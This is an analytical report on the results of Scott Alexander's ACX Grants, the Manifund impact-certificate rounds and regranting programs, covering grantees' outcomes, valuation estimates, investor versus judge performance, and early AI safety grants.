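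Morris planned to build a benchmark for this ability and study the effects of training models to do well on it. Alexander hoped the results could improve on existing ways of checking a model's reasoning and perhaps help with questions about AI consciousness. The main difficulty is that a model could learn to pass the test without gaining any insight into itself, for instance by remembering its past choices and guessing the rule behind them, as an outside observer would. A convincing result would show that training on one kind of decision also improves honesty about quite different kinds, and that the model explains its choices better than a second model that has seen them.

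David Rozado, a professor who studies political bias in language models, received $50,000, with help from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on expert forecasting. Rozado is building tools to test whether a model applies the same standards to evidence regardless of which side the evidence favors. For example, a researcher could show a model two versions of a minimum-wage study with identical methods but opposite conclusions. If the model criticizes the sample size in only one version, the conclusion probably affected its assessment. He also planned to test whether different instructions or further training would make models more neutral.

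Alexander's example was a future system that has surpassed human economists and does original research. Few people could then spot a slanted analysis. Such a system would need more than consistency, since a model could be equally careless about both studies and still pass a consistency test.

Aaron Silverbook's $5,000 grant pays for the computing to generate roughly 5,000 novels about well-behaved AI, at about $1 each. Some critics of AI safety argue that language models learn how to behave partly from stories, so writing constantly about dangerous AI could help bring it about. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, questioned this argument in a blog post, which ended by saying that if the critics were right, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve the alignment problem. Alexander meant this as a joke, but Silverbook, who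 was already working on an AI fiction publishing house with a cofounder, offered to generate the books.

The plan requires AI companies to include the novels in their training data. When Alexander announced the grant, he and Silverbook were still working out how to arrange that. Developers commonly filter out low-quality text, and Alexander described the publisher's product as slightly less sloppy than ordinary AI writing. Even if the novels are included, they might make up less than one word in 10,000 of the training data. Large models train on trillions of words, and the whole collection has 500 million if each novel has 100,000.

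A small share could still matter if very little other text describes a machine's good conduct in such detail, or if a developer used the novels in the last stage of training, when the same amount of text tends to have more influence. Researchers could test this without a large company's help by training two small models, identical except that only one is trained on the novels, and comparing how they behave when a task gives them a reason to lie or disobey. Without this comparison, good behavior in a model trained on the novels wouldn't show that the novels helped, because developers also train their models directly to behave well.

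Bengusu Ozcan's $30,000 grant also grew out of Alexander's work with the AI Futures Project. Alexander had helped with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over a few years, and was encouraged by its reception in the United States. Ozcan's team at the Center for Future Generations writes similar scenarios in Europe and presents them to EU policymakers. The grant covers office space, administration, and a dashboard of figures for the presentations.

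The dashboard will be easy to check. It will be harder to tell whether the grant achieved its purpose of making officials more aware of AI that could match people at most kinds of work, because officials can attend a briefing without taking it seriously. Ozcan could ask officials for their forecasts before a presentation and again six months later, and put the same questions to officials who hadn't attended. That would show whether the scenarios had changed the attendees' expectations, but not whether the new expectations were more accurate.

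## What Scott Alexander concluded from the results

Alexander ended his June 2025 follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten with lessons from the 73 projects in the first two grant rounds. He drew them from the grantees' updates and his memory of what he had thought of each applicant. He was unsure about many of the lessons and asked more experienced grantmakers to comment. He didn't sort the projects into groups and count them, so readers can check his lessons only against individual cases.

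### Which fields did well

Lobbying and advocacy groups impressed Alexander most. He named Good Ancestors, the kidney donation campaign, the land tax group and the Good Science Project, and wondered whether such groups were generally a better choice for a small program. A reader dismissed other grantmakers' worry that a group that looked excellent might take attention from better ones. The reader argued that people can raise this worry about almost any good project and nobody can test it, so funders should ignore it unless someone makes a detailed case.

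Lobbying can look very attractive on a rough calculation. Alexander thought the kidney bill could save more than 1,000 lives a year, or 10,000 over its ten-year trial. His first grant to the campaign was $50,000, which would save about ten lives if spent on bed nets. The grant would therefore be expected to save as many lives as bed nets if it raised the bill's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can detect a change that small, and knowing whether the bill passed would help little.

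He also called the animal welfare groups a standout success, but didn't know how many chickens a good grant should save. Farms hold so many animals, and so few people work to help them, that a competent group can help millions without visibly changing the total. The 30 million fish in Türkiye, for example, are about 4% of the country's farmed fish. Alexander didn't compare these results with how many animals other charities reach for the same money, which would help in judging them.

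Some readers questioned whether preventing a chick from hatching helps it. One thought that even a day of life might be better than none. The founder of Innovate Animal Ag replied that a chick's day in a hatchery is bad enough to be worth preventing, and that the machines generally work before the stage at which there is meaningful evidence that an embryo can feel pain.

Alexander was most ambivalent about science. Many of the researchers had published papers, but he couldn't tell whether the papers had changed anything useful. A coauthor of the survey on human challenge trials agreed that nobody could work out how much it contributed to any later change in policy. The coauthor still expected the paper to save more than enough lives to justify its cost. A coauthor isn't a neutral judge of that, but is right that a result can be valuable even when its effects are hard to measure.

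Another reader thought small science grants had little chance of finding neglected work. One graduate student can cost $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and a single paper several times that. Governments already run large programs to review and fund research, so scientists who apply to a blogger may expect specialists to turn them down. The reader recommended that Alexander, like some foundations, pay for a year of early work and continue only if the researcher then applies to a government agency. That would let Alexander follow the results without understanding the science, because the agency's reviewers would judge the early data.

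### Speed, clear writing and early doubts

Alexander came to believe that some people work about ten times as fast as others. He once sent a request to two or three teams, and before some of them had replied, the Manifold team had built what he needed and was pressing him to launch a trial. He also remembered hearing that successful startup founders answer email within minutes. A reader traced this to an interview with Sam Altman, who had written a program to compare founders' reply times and found that the best founders took minutes on average, while the bad ones took days.

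Alexander reasoned that everything takes much longer than people expect, so only unusually fast people get things done. This may be true of websites and new charities, but it is less useful for projects whose pace other people set. After more than three years, the team writing a hazard label for hormone-disrupting chemicals was still taking its technical standard through peer review, and said this was normal for a standard. Following up after one to three years also automatically favors fast workers.

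Funders would learn less from how quickly applicants reply if the applicants knew someone was timing them. One reader pointed out that graduate students with tyrannical professors answer email at all hours out of fear, which doesn't make them better scientists.

Alexander also concluded that good communicators, including bloggers, tended to do well with their grants. People who were hard to understand were more likely to disappoint him, even when their ideas seemed good. He admitted that this conclusion was self-serving, and he gave no examples. Clear writing may well reflect clear thinking, but a skilled writer could also have made an ordinary year sound impressive, because Alexander learned about most of the results from updates the grantees wrote. A fairer test would compare good and bad writers only on results that outsiders can verify, such as court rulings and published papers.

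His last lesson was that he should have taken his doubts more seriously. He had sometimes liked an idea but suspected that it would reach an interesting halfway point and then stall, and he wrote that he had been right in almost every such case. RaDVaC, the vaccine group, is a good example. Manifold is a partial counterexample, since he had admitted in 2021 that he had no idea how it would turn out. Valuebase is harder to classify because it succeeded as a company without clearly advancing land taxes.

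People tend to remember the doubts that came true, so Alexander could test this lesson by writing down a probability of success for every grant and scoring his predictions later.

### Do credentials matter?

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with impressive credentials, working in high-status ways, had usually done better than small, scrappy startups and charities. His main example was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had graduated from Yale and worked as an engineer at Google. The *New York Times* had profiled the group, and Open Philanthropy was already funding it. But many promising members of his blog's community had been about to start organizations "any day now" and then floundered, with Manifold the big exception.

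There are other exceptions. Two economics students carried out the Nigerian battery study for $13,000. A student in Pakistan invited Mike Saint-Antoine, who makes biology videos, to give an online lecture, and he ended up teaching a six-hour programming workshop to more than 100 people. Some grantees could belong to either group, such as Nathan Ashby, who started the Australian lobbying work and was both a regular commenter on the blog and a veteran political operative.

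One reader thought Alexander had confused credentials with the size of an organization. Innovate Animal Ag had a well-qualified founder but was also already operating when it won its grant, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered.

The sample is also small. Suppose 19 of 35 grantees with strong credentials delivered (54%), compared with 14 of 35 without them (40%). A gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in five even if credentials made no difference. Hindsight also biases the comparison, because a founder's background looks like an obvious sign of success once the project has worked. To avoid this, someone who didn't know the results would have to rate each person's credentials from the original applications.

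Another reader argued that the pattern could come from how Alexander chose. Suppose 100 people with credentials and 100 without apply, and each group includes 20 good projects. Alexander funds ten people from each group. He finds familiar credentials easier to judge, so he makes fewer mistakes with the first group, and seven of its projects succeed compared with three from the second, even though the two groups of applicants were equally good. In that case he should look for better ways to judge unknown people rather than avoid them.

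Several readers noted that venture capitalists also favor founders from famous universities. One reader replied that most venture capital firms earn poor returns, so their habits are weak evidence of what works.

Even if people with credentials succeed more often, a grant may make less difference to whether they succeed. In the example above, six of the seven successful teams with credentials might have found other money and succeeded anyway, compared with only one of the three successful teams without credentials. Alexander's grants would then have produced one additional success in the first group and two in the second, even though the second group had a much lower success rate.

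Innovate Animal Ag puzzled Alexander because it had every apparent advantage and still seemed to need his money. If it did need the money, his grant might have made a difference after all. He wondered whether he was "really just mad" that funding obviously good projects would be boring.

The group's founder replied that its merits were obvious to Alexander but not to most donors. It works with egg producers to find technology that benefits both them and the animals, which some animal advocates consider heretical, and most people who give to animals care mainly about pets. The founder estimated that about 90% of traditional animal welfare donors wouldn't fund the group. It might have raised the money elsewhere, but that would have taken much longer and could have pushed it toward less useful work that other funders found easier to understand. It had also hired several people through Alexander's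 blog.

This is a grantee's own account, but it plausibly explains the puzzle. A Yale degree can help a founder run an organization well even if it doesn't persuade donors who dislike the plan. Alexander could look for capable founders with plans that donors dislike by asking strong applicants who had turned them down and why.

One of Manifold's founders replied that the team would never have built the site without the grant competition. Alexander had doubted that he deserved full credit for it, since it was already online when he announced the grant. Two brothers had got to know Austin Chen online, and applying for the grant was the first thing the three decided to do together. The day after Chen flew in to meet the brothers, they had a final interview with Y Combinator, which turned them down. They then worked every day until Christmas and had the first version ready on the day Alexander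 told them they had won. His announcement immediately brought hundreds of users.

The money can't have paid for that first version, but the hope of winning may have prompted it. If both founders are right, the program made more difference to the team that an expert investor had rejected than to the one with better credentials.

### The applicants he turned down

Alexander would also need to know what happened to applicants who didn't get a grant to find out what the grants changed. A reader suggested asking them how far they had got without the money. Their answers might also reveal good projects he had missed and what those projects had in common.

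Alexander published a partial list of these applicants in the two-part *ACX Grants ++*. He had asked people still looking for money, in *Resubmit And Summarize Your Proposals For Grants ++*, to condense their proposals into one paragraph by January 28, 2022. The list includes more than 100 of the replies. He removed trolls, companies without a charitable purpose and a few proposals that offended him, but left in projects he thought were terrible or certain to fail.

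One applicant wanted $20,000 to outline a legal system for Mars, and another wanted £150,000 for a year-long trial of an organization to support independent AI safety researchers in London. The second part of Alexander's list includes a wiki on how to rebuild civilization after a disaster and a $3,120 pilot of a water-fight league for children addicted to screens.

Neither of his follow-ups covers these projects, but outsiders could check many of them. For example, Scott Shambaugh wanted $1,000 to give a presentation at a scientific conference in the summer of 2022 on a free software library for handling uncertainty, and the conference's records would show whether he did. Some other projects were already running. UniReach, a British charity, had organized mentoring for thousands of university applicants and wanted money for an app. A fair comparison would have to be based on whether UniReach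 built the app, not on whether the charity still exists.

Results for both groups would show how much difference the grants made. By this report's count, 35 of the 73 funded projects (48%) delivered what they had proposed. If 30% of similar unfunded projects also delivered, the grants would have raised the rate by 18 percentage points, or about 13 additional projects for $3 million, roughly $230,000 each. If 45% did, the grants would have added only about two.

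Similar unfunded projects are hard to find because Alexander rejected many applicants for good reasons. A more useful comparison would be with people he turned down for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the lack of a qualified evaluator. The five or six grants he cut at the last minute to give more to oxfendazole would be better still, since he had already decided to fund them, but that group is tiny and he didn't name them.

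The published list has its own biases. Everyone on it had applied again, so they may have been unusually persistent or have failed to find money elsewhere. Readers may also have funded some of them, since that was the purpose of the list. The 2024 round has a similar problem, because Manifund let applicants without direct grants try to raise money from investors. People Alexander rejected also have less reason to answer his email than people he paid. A comparison would therefore work best if it used only public evidence for both groups.

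### Was it worth $3 million?

Alexander estimated the value of the first two rounds, which had cost about $3 million. He valued the companies that came out of them at about $50 million in total. A company's earliest investors usually get about 5% of it, so if the program had been an investor, its shares would have been worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be startups. If the other four-fifths did equally well, they were worth four times as much, or $10 million. That would bring the total to $12.5 million, about four times the cost.

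The result depends mainly on the assumption that the charities did as well as the companies. Alexander didn't measure anything the charities had achieved. He got their figure by multiplying the companies' figure by four, so the charities account for 80% of the total whatever they did. It's also unclear what "equally well" would mean, because a company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect, and a study of lead recycling has no market value.

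The value of the companies is uncertain too. In a footnote, Alexander valued Manifold at $22 million and Highway Pharmaceuticals, Trevor Klee's drug company, at $5 million. He wrote that Valuebase had raised $14 million, "suggesting a valuation in the mid 9 digits", which would be around $500 million. But he valued all three together at $50 million to $100 million. That leaves $23 million to $73 million for Valuebase, so he probably meant 8 digits.

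The same footnote describes Manifold as the most valuable of the three, which is true only if Valuebase was worth less than $22 million. Elsewhere in the post, Alexander called Valuebase "worth $14 million". He may therefore have mistaken the money it had raised for its value and then corrected only part of the footnote. Klee pointed out the error in a comment and guessed that Valuebase was worth three to five times what it had raised.

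The table repeats Alexander's calculation with different values for Valuebase.

| Assumption | Value of the companies | 5% share | Charities, at four times the share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuebase is worth nothing | $27 million | $1.4 million | $5.4 million | $7 million |
| Alexander's round figure | $50 million | $2.5 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Klee's guess | $69–97 million | $3.5–4.9 million | $14–19 million | $17–24 million |
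| Valuebase is worth $500 million | $527 million | $26 million | $105 million | $132 million |

The total is above $3 million in every row, but only because of the charities' column or, in the last two rows, one company. The donors owned no shares, so they could not spend any of this money on future grants.

Alexander called the estimate a sanity check, not a real number. He thought it might be too high, because much of the value came from one unusually successful company, or too low, because the program aimed to do good and any market value was a side effect.

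Even if the total is right, it doesn't show that the grants did more good than bed nets, the standard he had accepted in 2022. If saving a life with bed nets costs $5,000, $3 million would have saved about 600 people. A benefit of $12.5 million would equal that only if each life were worth about $21,000, far less than the values governments normally use in deciding how much to spend on safety.

Alexander also listed what his grantees had achieved, but found few finished results, since he mostly funded research and new charities. One reader thought that one or two of the best projects, such as Innovate Animal Ag, easily justified all the spending. Alexander didn't think the results made it obvious that he should continue, but he was leaning toward another round. He planned to first show the results to his funders, some of whom were experienced venture capitalists, and ask whether they had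 got good value.

### Questions for the next round

Before opening the 2025 round, Alexander asked readers in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* how he should change the rules. He wasn't sure whether to fund companies at all. Some of his best grants had gone to them, but companies can also seek money from venture capitalists, and he already sent promising applicants to several he knew. If these experts turned a company down, he thought he should be suspicious of it. But a company might be slightly too unprofitable for an investor and still deserve support because of the good it would do.

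Alex Toussaint, who builds the mosquito drones, replied that he couldn't have got the same support from an investor in France, where he is based. In his experience, venture capitalists want polished slides and a chance to sell the company for a billion dollars within a few years, and many useful projects can't offer that. Another reader wanted Alexander to reserve the money for charities, which find it much harder to raise funds because they have no shares to sell.

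If he funded companies, Alexander could donate the money or invest it. Successful investments might pay for later rounds, but investing would require legal work and expertise he lacked. Owning shares could also make him reluctant to fund a competitor. A venture capitalist among the readers favored investing, partly because applicants would have to set up a company and agree on who owned it, which might discourage those likely to lose interest. Others feared managing investments would take too much time from his writing.

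Alexander was also unhappy about research groups that took a grant as charities and later became companies. Later investors would get shares while the original donors got nothing, which made him feel like a chump. But he saw no real way to write a contract for shares in a company that didn't exist yet. One reader who had donated to a charity that became a company felt the same way at first, but eventually decided that the donation had one of the best results of any they had made. In 2025 Alexander tried investing after all, with terms that gave the program a claim on some grantees' future shares.

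Some applicants wanted Alexander's endorsement but not his money. This was reasonable, since several grantees had told him that the publicity had helped them more than the cash. Klee said the credibility had helped him a lot, and Alexander (2025) told applicants in *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* that some earlier winners had used the attention to attract larger funders or investors.

Alexander realized that his endorsement would become worthless if he gave it to everyone, even though endorsements cost nothing directly and so almost any project would seem to deserve one. He considered endorsing only projects to which he would have given $10,000, but then it would have been easier to get $5,000 from him than an endorsement without money. One reader suggested having every applicant name a sum, without telling the evaluators which applicants actually wanted the money. Anyone who won without wanting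 it would get the endorsement, and the money would go to the next project on the list.

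## Rounds in which investors chose the projects

In the 2026 retrospective *What happened to impact markets?*, Austin Chen, who built Manifund's first website with Rachel Weinberg, recalls that after the first ACX round, Alexander wanted to fund projects without picking the winners himself. Chen and Alexander both liked impact certificates, which drew on proposals by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and by Vitalik Buterin.

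A certificate works like a share in a startup. Suppose a founder needs $1,000 and values the project at $2,000. An investor pays $1,000 for half of the certificate, and the founder starts work. If a retroactive funder later values the result at $5,000 and buys the whole certificate at that price, the investor and the founder get $2,500 each. If the funder pays only $400, the investor gets back $200. A grantmaker who doubts a plan can wait to see the result, because an investor who disagrees can fund the work first and be paid later if it succeeds.

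Alexander and Manifund tried this in 2023 with small forecasting projects, a subject he felt able to judge. He said he would spend $20,000 to $40,000 on certificates after about six months. Each founder set a minimum price, and investors bid for shares in an auction. *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update* told bidders that only accredited investors could take part, which roughly meant people who earned over $200,000 a year or were worth over $1 million.

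### What the judges paid

Investors funded 18 projects. (Manifund later counted 20 prize winners and didn't explain the difference.) Five judges, including Alexander and Chen, then put a dollar value on each result, and the median of the five became the offer for the whole certificate. At those prices, investors made money on one project and lost money on the other 17. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, so investors profited on three of the 18.

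Investors had paid $33,220. The judges' medians came to $21,125, and the two raised offers brought the total to $31,125. Some founders had kept shares and took part of that payout, and two of them alone were due about $4,300. Investors as a group could therefore get back at most $26,800, a loss of at least 19%.

The table covers the four projects for which Alexander gave enough detail to calculate a return.

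| Project | What investors paid | Final offer for the whole certificate | Returned per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality course at the University of Maryland | $300 for all of it | $7,500 | $25.00 |
| OPTIC, a college forecasting tournament | $3,306 for 66% (the largest investor) | $9,200 | $1.84 |
| Manifolio, a calculator for sizing bets | $4,000 for 75% | $9,200 | $1.73 |
| Study of long-run forecasts | $3,000 for nearly all of it | $2,000 | $0.67 |

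Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, wanted to run workshops on rationality and effective altruism. He expected about 10 students and got 60. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole certificate for $300 and it returned $7,500, so Cosman made $7,200 and Morawski got nothing beyond the $300. Alexander regretted this and offered to cover some of Morawski's other expenses. The 25-fold return therefore partly reflects how cheaply Morawski sold the certificate.

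Alexander also tried to value the course from first principles. If Morawski taught for three years and 5% of his students became committed members of the movement, that would be nine people, about four of whom wouldn't have joined otherwise. One of the four might pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and another might take a useful job. Alexander thought each of those two could produce $100,000 of charitable value. That adds up to $200,000, but he suggested $100,000 for the course. He noticed that this kind of reasoning makes teaching people about effective altruism look better than any other grant. Most of the judges settled on a value of $5,000 to $10,000.

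One reader found it close to parody that a panel of rationalists had given its best return to a course on rationalism. Alexander replied that the course had kept 60 students for a year, far better than he would have predicted from the proposal. That is a fair reason to call the course well run, but it doesn't rule out that the judges overvalued the subject. Alexander thought the course had only a marginal connection to forecasting.

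Several other projects delivered what they promised. OPTIC's first tournament drew 31 competitors, and its organizers were planning three more. David Rhys-Bernard's project produced a paper based on 25,000 forecasts of the long-term effects of seven experiments. Expert forecasters did better than academics by some measures. One participant, however, admitted that none of the promised code, data or paper had appeared, and said they had overestimated how much attention they would give the project for $540.

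### Investors against judges

The round looks like a test of whether a crowd of investors chooses projects as well as a panel does. Alexander thought the investors had chosen badly, and his main examples were one project they funded and one they didn't.

The best-funded project spent about $8,000 subsidizing markets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction site. It went as planned, but the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there. Chen pointed out that a relative of the project's founder had supplied $7,400 of the money, so the project's funding is weak evidence of what independent investors wanted. He calculated that, without that $7,400, investors had spent about $26,000 for $21,000 to $31,000 of value, which seemed reasonable to him. However, he left the Polymarket project's judged value in the total, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the investors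 did.

Investors declined to fund the Base Rate Times, a site that presents prediction-market odds in the style of a newspaper. Its founder built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000, more than all but one of the funded projects before the raised offers. But he had asked investors to value it at $20,000. Anyone who agreed would have lost 70% of their money, so investors were right to refuse, even though the project was good. An ordinary grantmaker could have paid whatever the site cost to build. In the auction, the founder had to guess what his work would be worth to strangers, and he misjudged it, as did Morawski, who guessed too low.

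A reader suggested copying venture capital, where founders usually sell a fairly standard share and investors' demand helps set the price. Every founder in the grant round might have to sell 75%, for example. The organizers were interested in trying this.

The test also favored the judges, because their opinion decided which projects counted as successes. An investor who backed something valuable that the judges didn't appreciate would lose money. Some readers therefore wanted the judges to write a paragraph on each proposal before the auction, which might have warned investors off the Polymarket project. Alexander answered that for a round with 500 applications, this would take longer than judging them the usual way. He hoped a mature market would have many buyers with different tastes, so investors wouldn't need to predict any one panel's opinion.

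The judges also disagreed with one another. Devansh Mehta was building a market in certificates for investigative journalism in India. Four of the five judges suggested fairly small sums for it, and the median was $1,000, but Marcus Abramovitch, who was on the panel because he was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, proposed $50,000. He later said he saw a 5–10% chance of the project being worth more than $1 million, which would justify at least $50,000. Chen thought that was crazy for some design mock-ups and a little code.

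Because the judges' figures were combined by taking the median, Abramovitch's high bid had no more effect than a bid of $1,001 would have. If the other four had each said $1,000, an average would have given Mehta $10,800. A median protects the funder against one eccentric judge. It also discards minority opinions, which certificates are supposed to reward, though those are opinions held before a project starts rather than after.

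Alexander felt he had failed Mehta. Certificates were meant to spare funders from predicting the future, but Mehta's project was unfinished after six months, so the judges had to predict it anyway. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor either $1,000 immediately or a later sale for between $0 and $10,000, depending on how the project turned out. Waiting had the higher expected payment if they saw more than a 10% chance of the full $10,000.

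Alexander gave the whole trial a 4 out of 10. Nobody had found a way to cheat, and some projects were good, but he and Chen doubted the investors' choices. The market was also artificial, with one group of buyers, a fixed budget and a compulsory sale after six months. Chen gave the trial a 6. He now thought a selective organization paying close attention to each early project might choose better than a competitive market, but he suspected that admitting only rich investors had kept out some good judges.

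In its review at the end of 2023, Manifund raised the rating to 7, mainly because the system had worked from start to finish. Manifund thought the projects were not quite as good as those in the first ACX round, but couldn't tell whether this was due to the certificates, the much smaller budget or the narrow subject.

### The 2024 market

The next test was larger and open to all investors, not just wealthy ones, but they could only give their winnings to charity. About 140 of the 2024 applicants without a direct grant qualified and expressed interest. Only 44 had completed the paperwork when Alexander announced the market, though the number later reached 53.

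Alexander expected AI safety projects to reach the market more often than others, because he was reluctant to judge them himself. He also planned to screen out dangerous ones, since certificates can reward reckless projects. A project with an even chance of doing $1 million worth of good or $2 million worth of harm does $500,000 worth of harm on average. But an investor has an even chance of selling its certificate for up to $1 million, and loses only the purchase price if the project goes wrong.

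According to Manifund, twelve projects reached their minimum funding and raised a total of about $50,000. Alexander gave out roughly 27 times as much in direct grants that year. Those grants had already funded most of the obviously good proposals, so investors were choosing among projects that an expert panel had passed over. The results would therefore have been a poor comparison of direct grants and investor choice even if investors had been keen to invest.

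Partway through the round, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The money came from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, who added $5,000 for a volunteer whose comments impressed him. If the $50,000 of apparent demand includes the volunteers' $17,000, about a third of it came from his gift. The volunteers wrote detailed comments that founders appreciated, and most enjoyed the work. But $500 was too little for most projects, many volunteers struggled to coordinate, and some strongly disliked being told to seek a profit.

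Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, a set of play-money markets, shows nine projects that reached their minimum. They include a book on education for parents, an attempt to use a hybrid car to chip wood and generate electricity, and an expansion of Legal Impact for Chickens, which had won a direct grant in 2021. Manifund names a tenth, Cameron Jones's online Turing test, in which players try to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

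Four of these ten had some connection with AI safety:

- AI Safety Tokyo raised money for its first year.
- Aditya Arpitha Prasad planned to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore. Manifund's staff had often heard alignment researchers say that this fan novel first interested them in the field.
- Alex Khurgin wanted to make three videos on important causes, one of them about AI risk.
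- Jones had already built his game, which became popular enough that he had to shut it down because of the cost. Chen thought it could help research on deception by AI systems.

Investors didn't take up every AI proposal. A study of how human-level AI might disrupt the economy failed to reach its minimum.

It is much harder to find out what the twelve delivered. Alexander left them out of his 2025 follow-up, and Manifund's page for the round lists no results. Legal Impact for Chickens was still active in 2025, but it had several sources of funding, so nobody can credit its lawsuits to the certificate. The organizers don't appear to have said publicly whether the AI projects sent out their books or made their videos.

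### The promised payments

Five funders had agreed to consider buying certificates after a year: the next ACX round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and two other EA Funds, one for animal welfare and one for building the movement. Alexander told investors that a funder would pay the amount it would have granted in advance, divided by the probability of success (as quoted in Munn 2024, *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*). If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference went well.

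An investor who bought that certificate for $20,000 would have an even chance of receiving $40,000 or nothing, and so would break even on average. To expect a profit, investors had to buy below the price a funder would have paid, or know something the funder didn't. This is sensible in principle, because it pays investors for finding what grantmakers miss. But a year later, the funder has to work out what it would have offered without knowing the result.

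Alexander saw the problem by mid-2025, when he called the promised standard "meaningless/underspecified". His evaluators would see a project's record as well as its plan, so they couldn't treat it like a new application. He considered asking them what the outcome was worth. The alternative closest to his promise was to disguise each finished project as a new charity and see whether they would fund it, but he called this a "complicated web of lies" and couldn't see how to arrange it.

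A year was also too short to judge some proposals. In the comments on *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, Manifund's invitation to investors, a reader pointed to one applicant who wanted to study for a doctorate and another who wanted to distribute books. The reader thought funders would know little more about the impact of either after 12 months, so investors would mostly be guessing how the same funders would judge the same information. Manifund replied that a lot can happen in a year; the student might fail to get a place, or the person with the books might take the money and disappear. Knowing this would help funders see whether a project had delivered, but the reader doubted they could tell whether it had done any good.

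The payments were due in 2025. Alexander hadn't got to the certificates when he announced that year's grants on Astral Codex Ten in October, and said he would announce them later. He seems not to have done so by early December 2026. A reader researching retroactive funding asked for news on the forum page for Manifund's invitation, but had no answer as of August 2026. Manifold's market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* doesn't show the outcome either. It was still open in September 2025, with nearly every project at 50%.

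The funders may still pay, but the delay has removed much of the experiment's value, because investors were supposed to use the prices to learn which of their choices had been good. The delay also gives investors a reason to pay less next time. They had valued the twelve projects at about $200,000 in total, but if they now saw only a 50% chance that any funder would pay, the same projects would be worth half as much to them, however promising the work.

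### Manifund's verdict

By spring 2024, before any payments were due, Manifund had become less enthusiastic about certificates. It had struggled to attract investors and hadn't found a case in which certificates "led to better funding decisions". It based this judgment on the ACX rounds and several other small experiments.

In the most informative of these rounds, Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects that improved Manifold or built on it. It offered to buy certificates every month, but each offer covered only the work done so far. Holders expected the finished work to be worth more, so nobody sold until the last offer. Manifund also added an automatic trader so that people could buy and sell at any time. Prices stayed too high, perhaps because people who didn't already own shares had no way to bet against a project. The best projects had raised no money from investors, and Manifund concluded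 that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

Certificates suited essay contests even less, because an essay costs little to write and its author rarely needs an investor. Manifund signed up only five entries from an Open Philanthropy contest on AI, and none of them won. A later contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, attracted no investors.

These failures came mostly from small scale and inconvenience. A certificate needs a founder, an investor and a funder who all understand the scheme, and at $4,000 per project, explaining it can take more effort than the better choices are worth. In *What happened to impact markets?*, Chen accepts that the plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". He still thinks markets could direct very large sums better than any central committee, and that AI could make unusual projects easier to value. Few of his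 colleagues seem to share his interest. No one signed up for a session he proposed on the subject at a 2026 conference, although Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers.

Chen now suggests that many charitable founders should simply start companies. Small funders could buy ordinary shares early, and large ones could later pay the company a prize for good work. Both arrangements would use laws and customs that investors already understand. One reader replied that this was close to what they had thought an impact market was.

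## Manifund's regrantors and their early AI safety grants

Manifund's other main program, regranting, has no investors. A donor gives money to Manifund and divides it among the regrantors, who spend it on projects they choose. When Manifund launched the program in July 2023, it expected most grants to begin with a conversation between a regrantor and a recipient and to take less than two weeks. Regrantors could also fund proposals posted on Manifund's website. Manifund's staff check that each grant is legal, legitimate and consistent with the charity's mission, but mostly leave the choice of project to the regrantor.

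The website lists each grant's regrantor, recipient and amount, along with the regrantor's reasons. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. The first regrantors were unpaid, and most had other jobs.

### The Future Fund's trial

The FTX Future Fund pioneered this approach in 2022. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) describes the fund's first four months, when it tried three ways of giving money away.

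| Method | Grants and investments | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million |
| Open call | 69, from more than 1,700 applications | about $26 million |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | about $73 million |

The fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after checking for possible harm and conflicts of interest. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and recommended paying Leach to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for Leach to choose it over an offer from a law firm.

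The fund liked regranting best. Its staff would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and they spent less than half as much time per dollar as they did on the open call, not counting the regrantors' time.

The Future Fund's open call went somewhat worse than expected. The fund had hoped to attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the movement or working on the same problems. The short deadline may explain part of this. A reader of the fund's update pointed out that applicants had only three weeks, which is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a plan.

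These were early impressions by the people running the trial, based on how promising the projects looked. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The regrantors' judgment therefore decided only about $6 million of the grants, and their main contribution was finding projects. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

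The fund had partly randomized who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, which might eventually have allowed a fair comparison of the two groups. It doesn't seem to have published one before FTX collapsed that November.

### Manifund's first year

Manifund started with much less money and two kinds of regrantor. An anonymous donor chose five well-known people, who could each give away up to about $400,000. Manifund chose another eleven, many with little or no grantmaking experience, and gave them about $50,000 each to regrant.

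In its 2023 review, Manifund rated the small budgets 8 out of 10 and the large ones 7. The well-known regrantors had good judgment but little time, and $400,000 wasn't enough to make them look hard for projects. The exception was Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, who made nine grants. Much of the money in the large budgets was still unspent in December. Three of the regrantors with large budgets then recommended so many grants that Manifund ran out of money and had to reject two that it would normally have approved.

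At a midpoint review in September, the donor thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund found the projects' quality hard to assess because it had recruited regrantors for knowledge that its own staff lacked. It also noticed that regrantors had little contact with grantees after funding them.

### The six successes

By 2026 Manifund had regranted about $5.2 million and was raising money for another year. In its appeal, Manifund listed six successes, most of them from 2023.

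| Project | Money and date | Regrantors | Result, according to Manifund | First money? |
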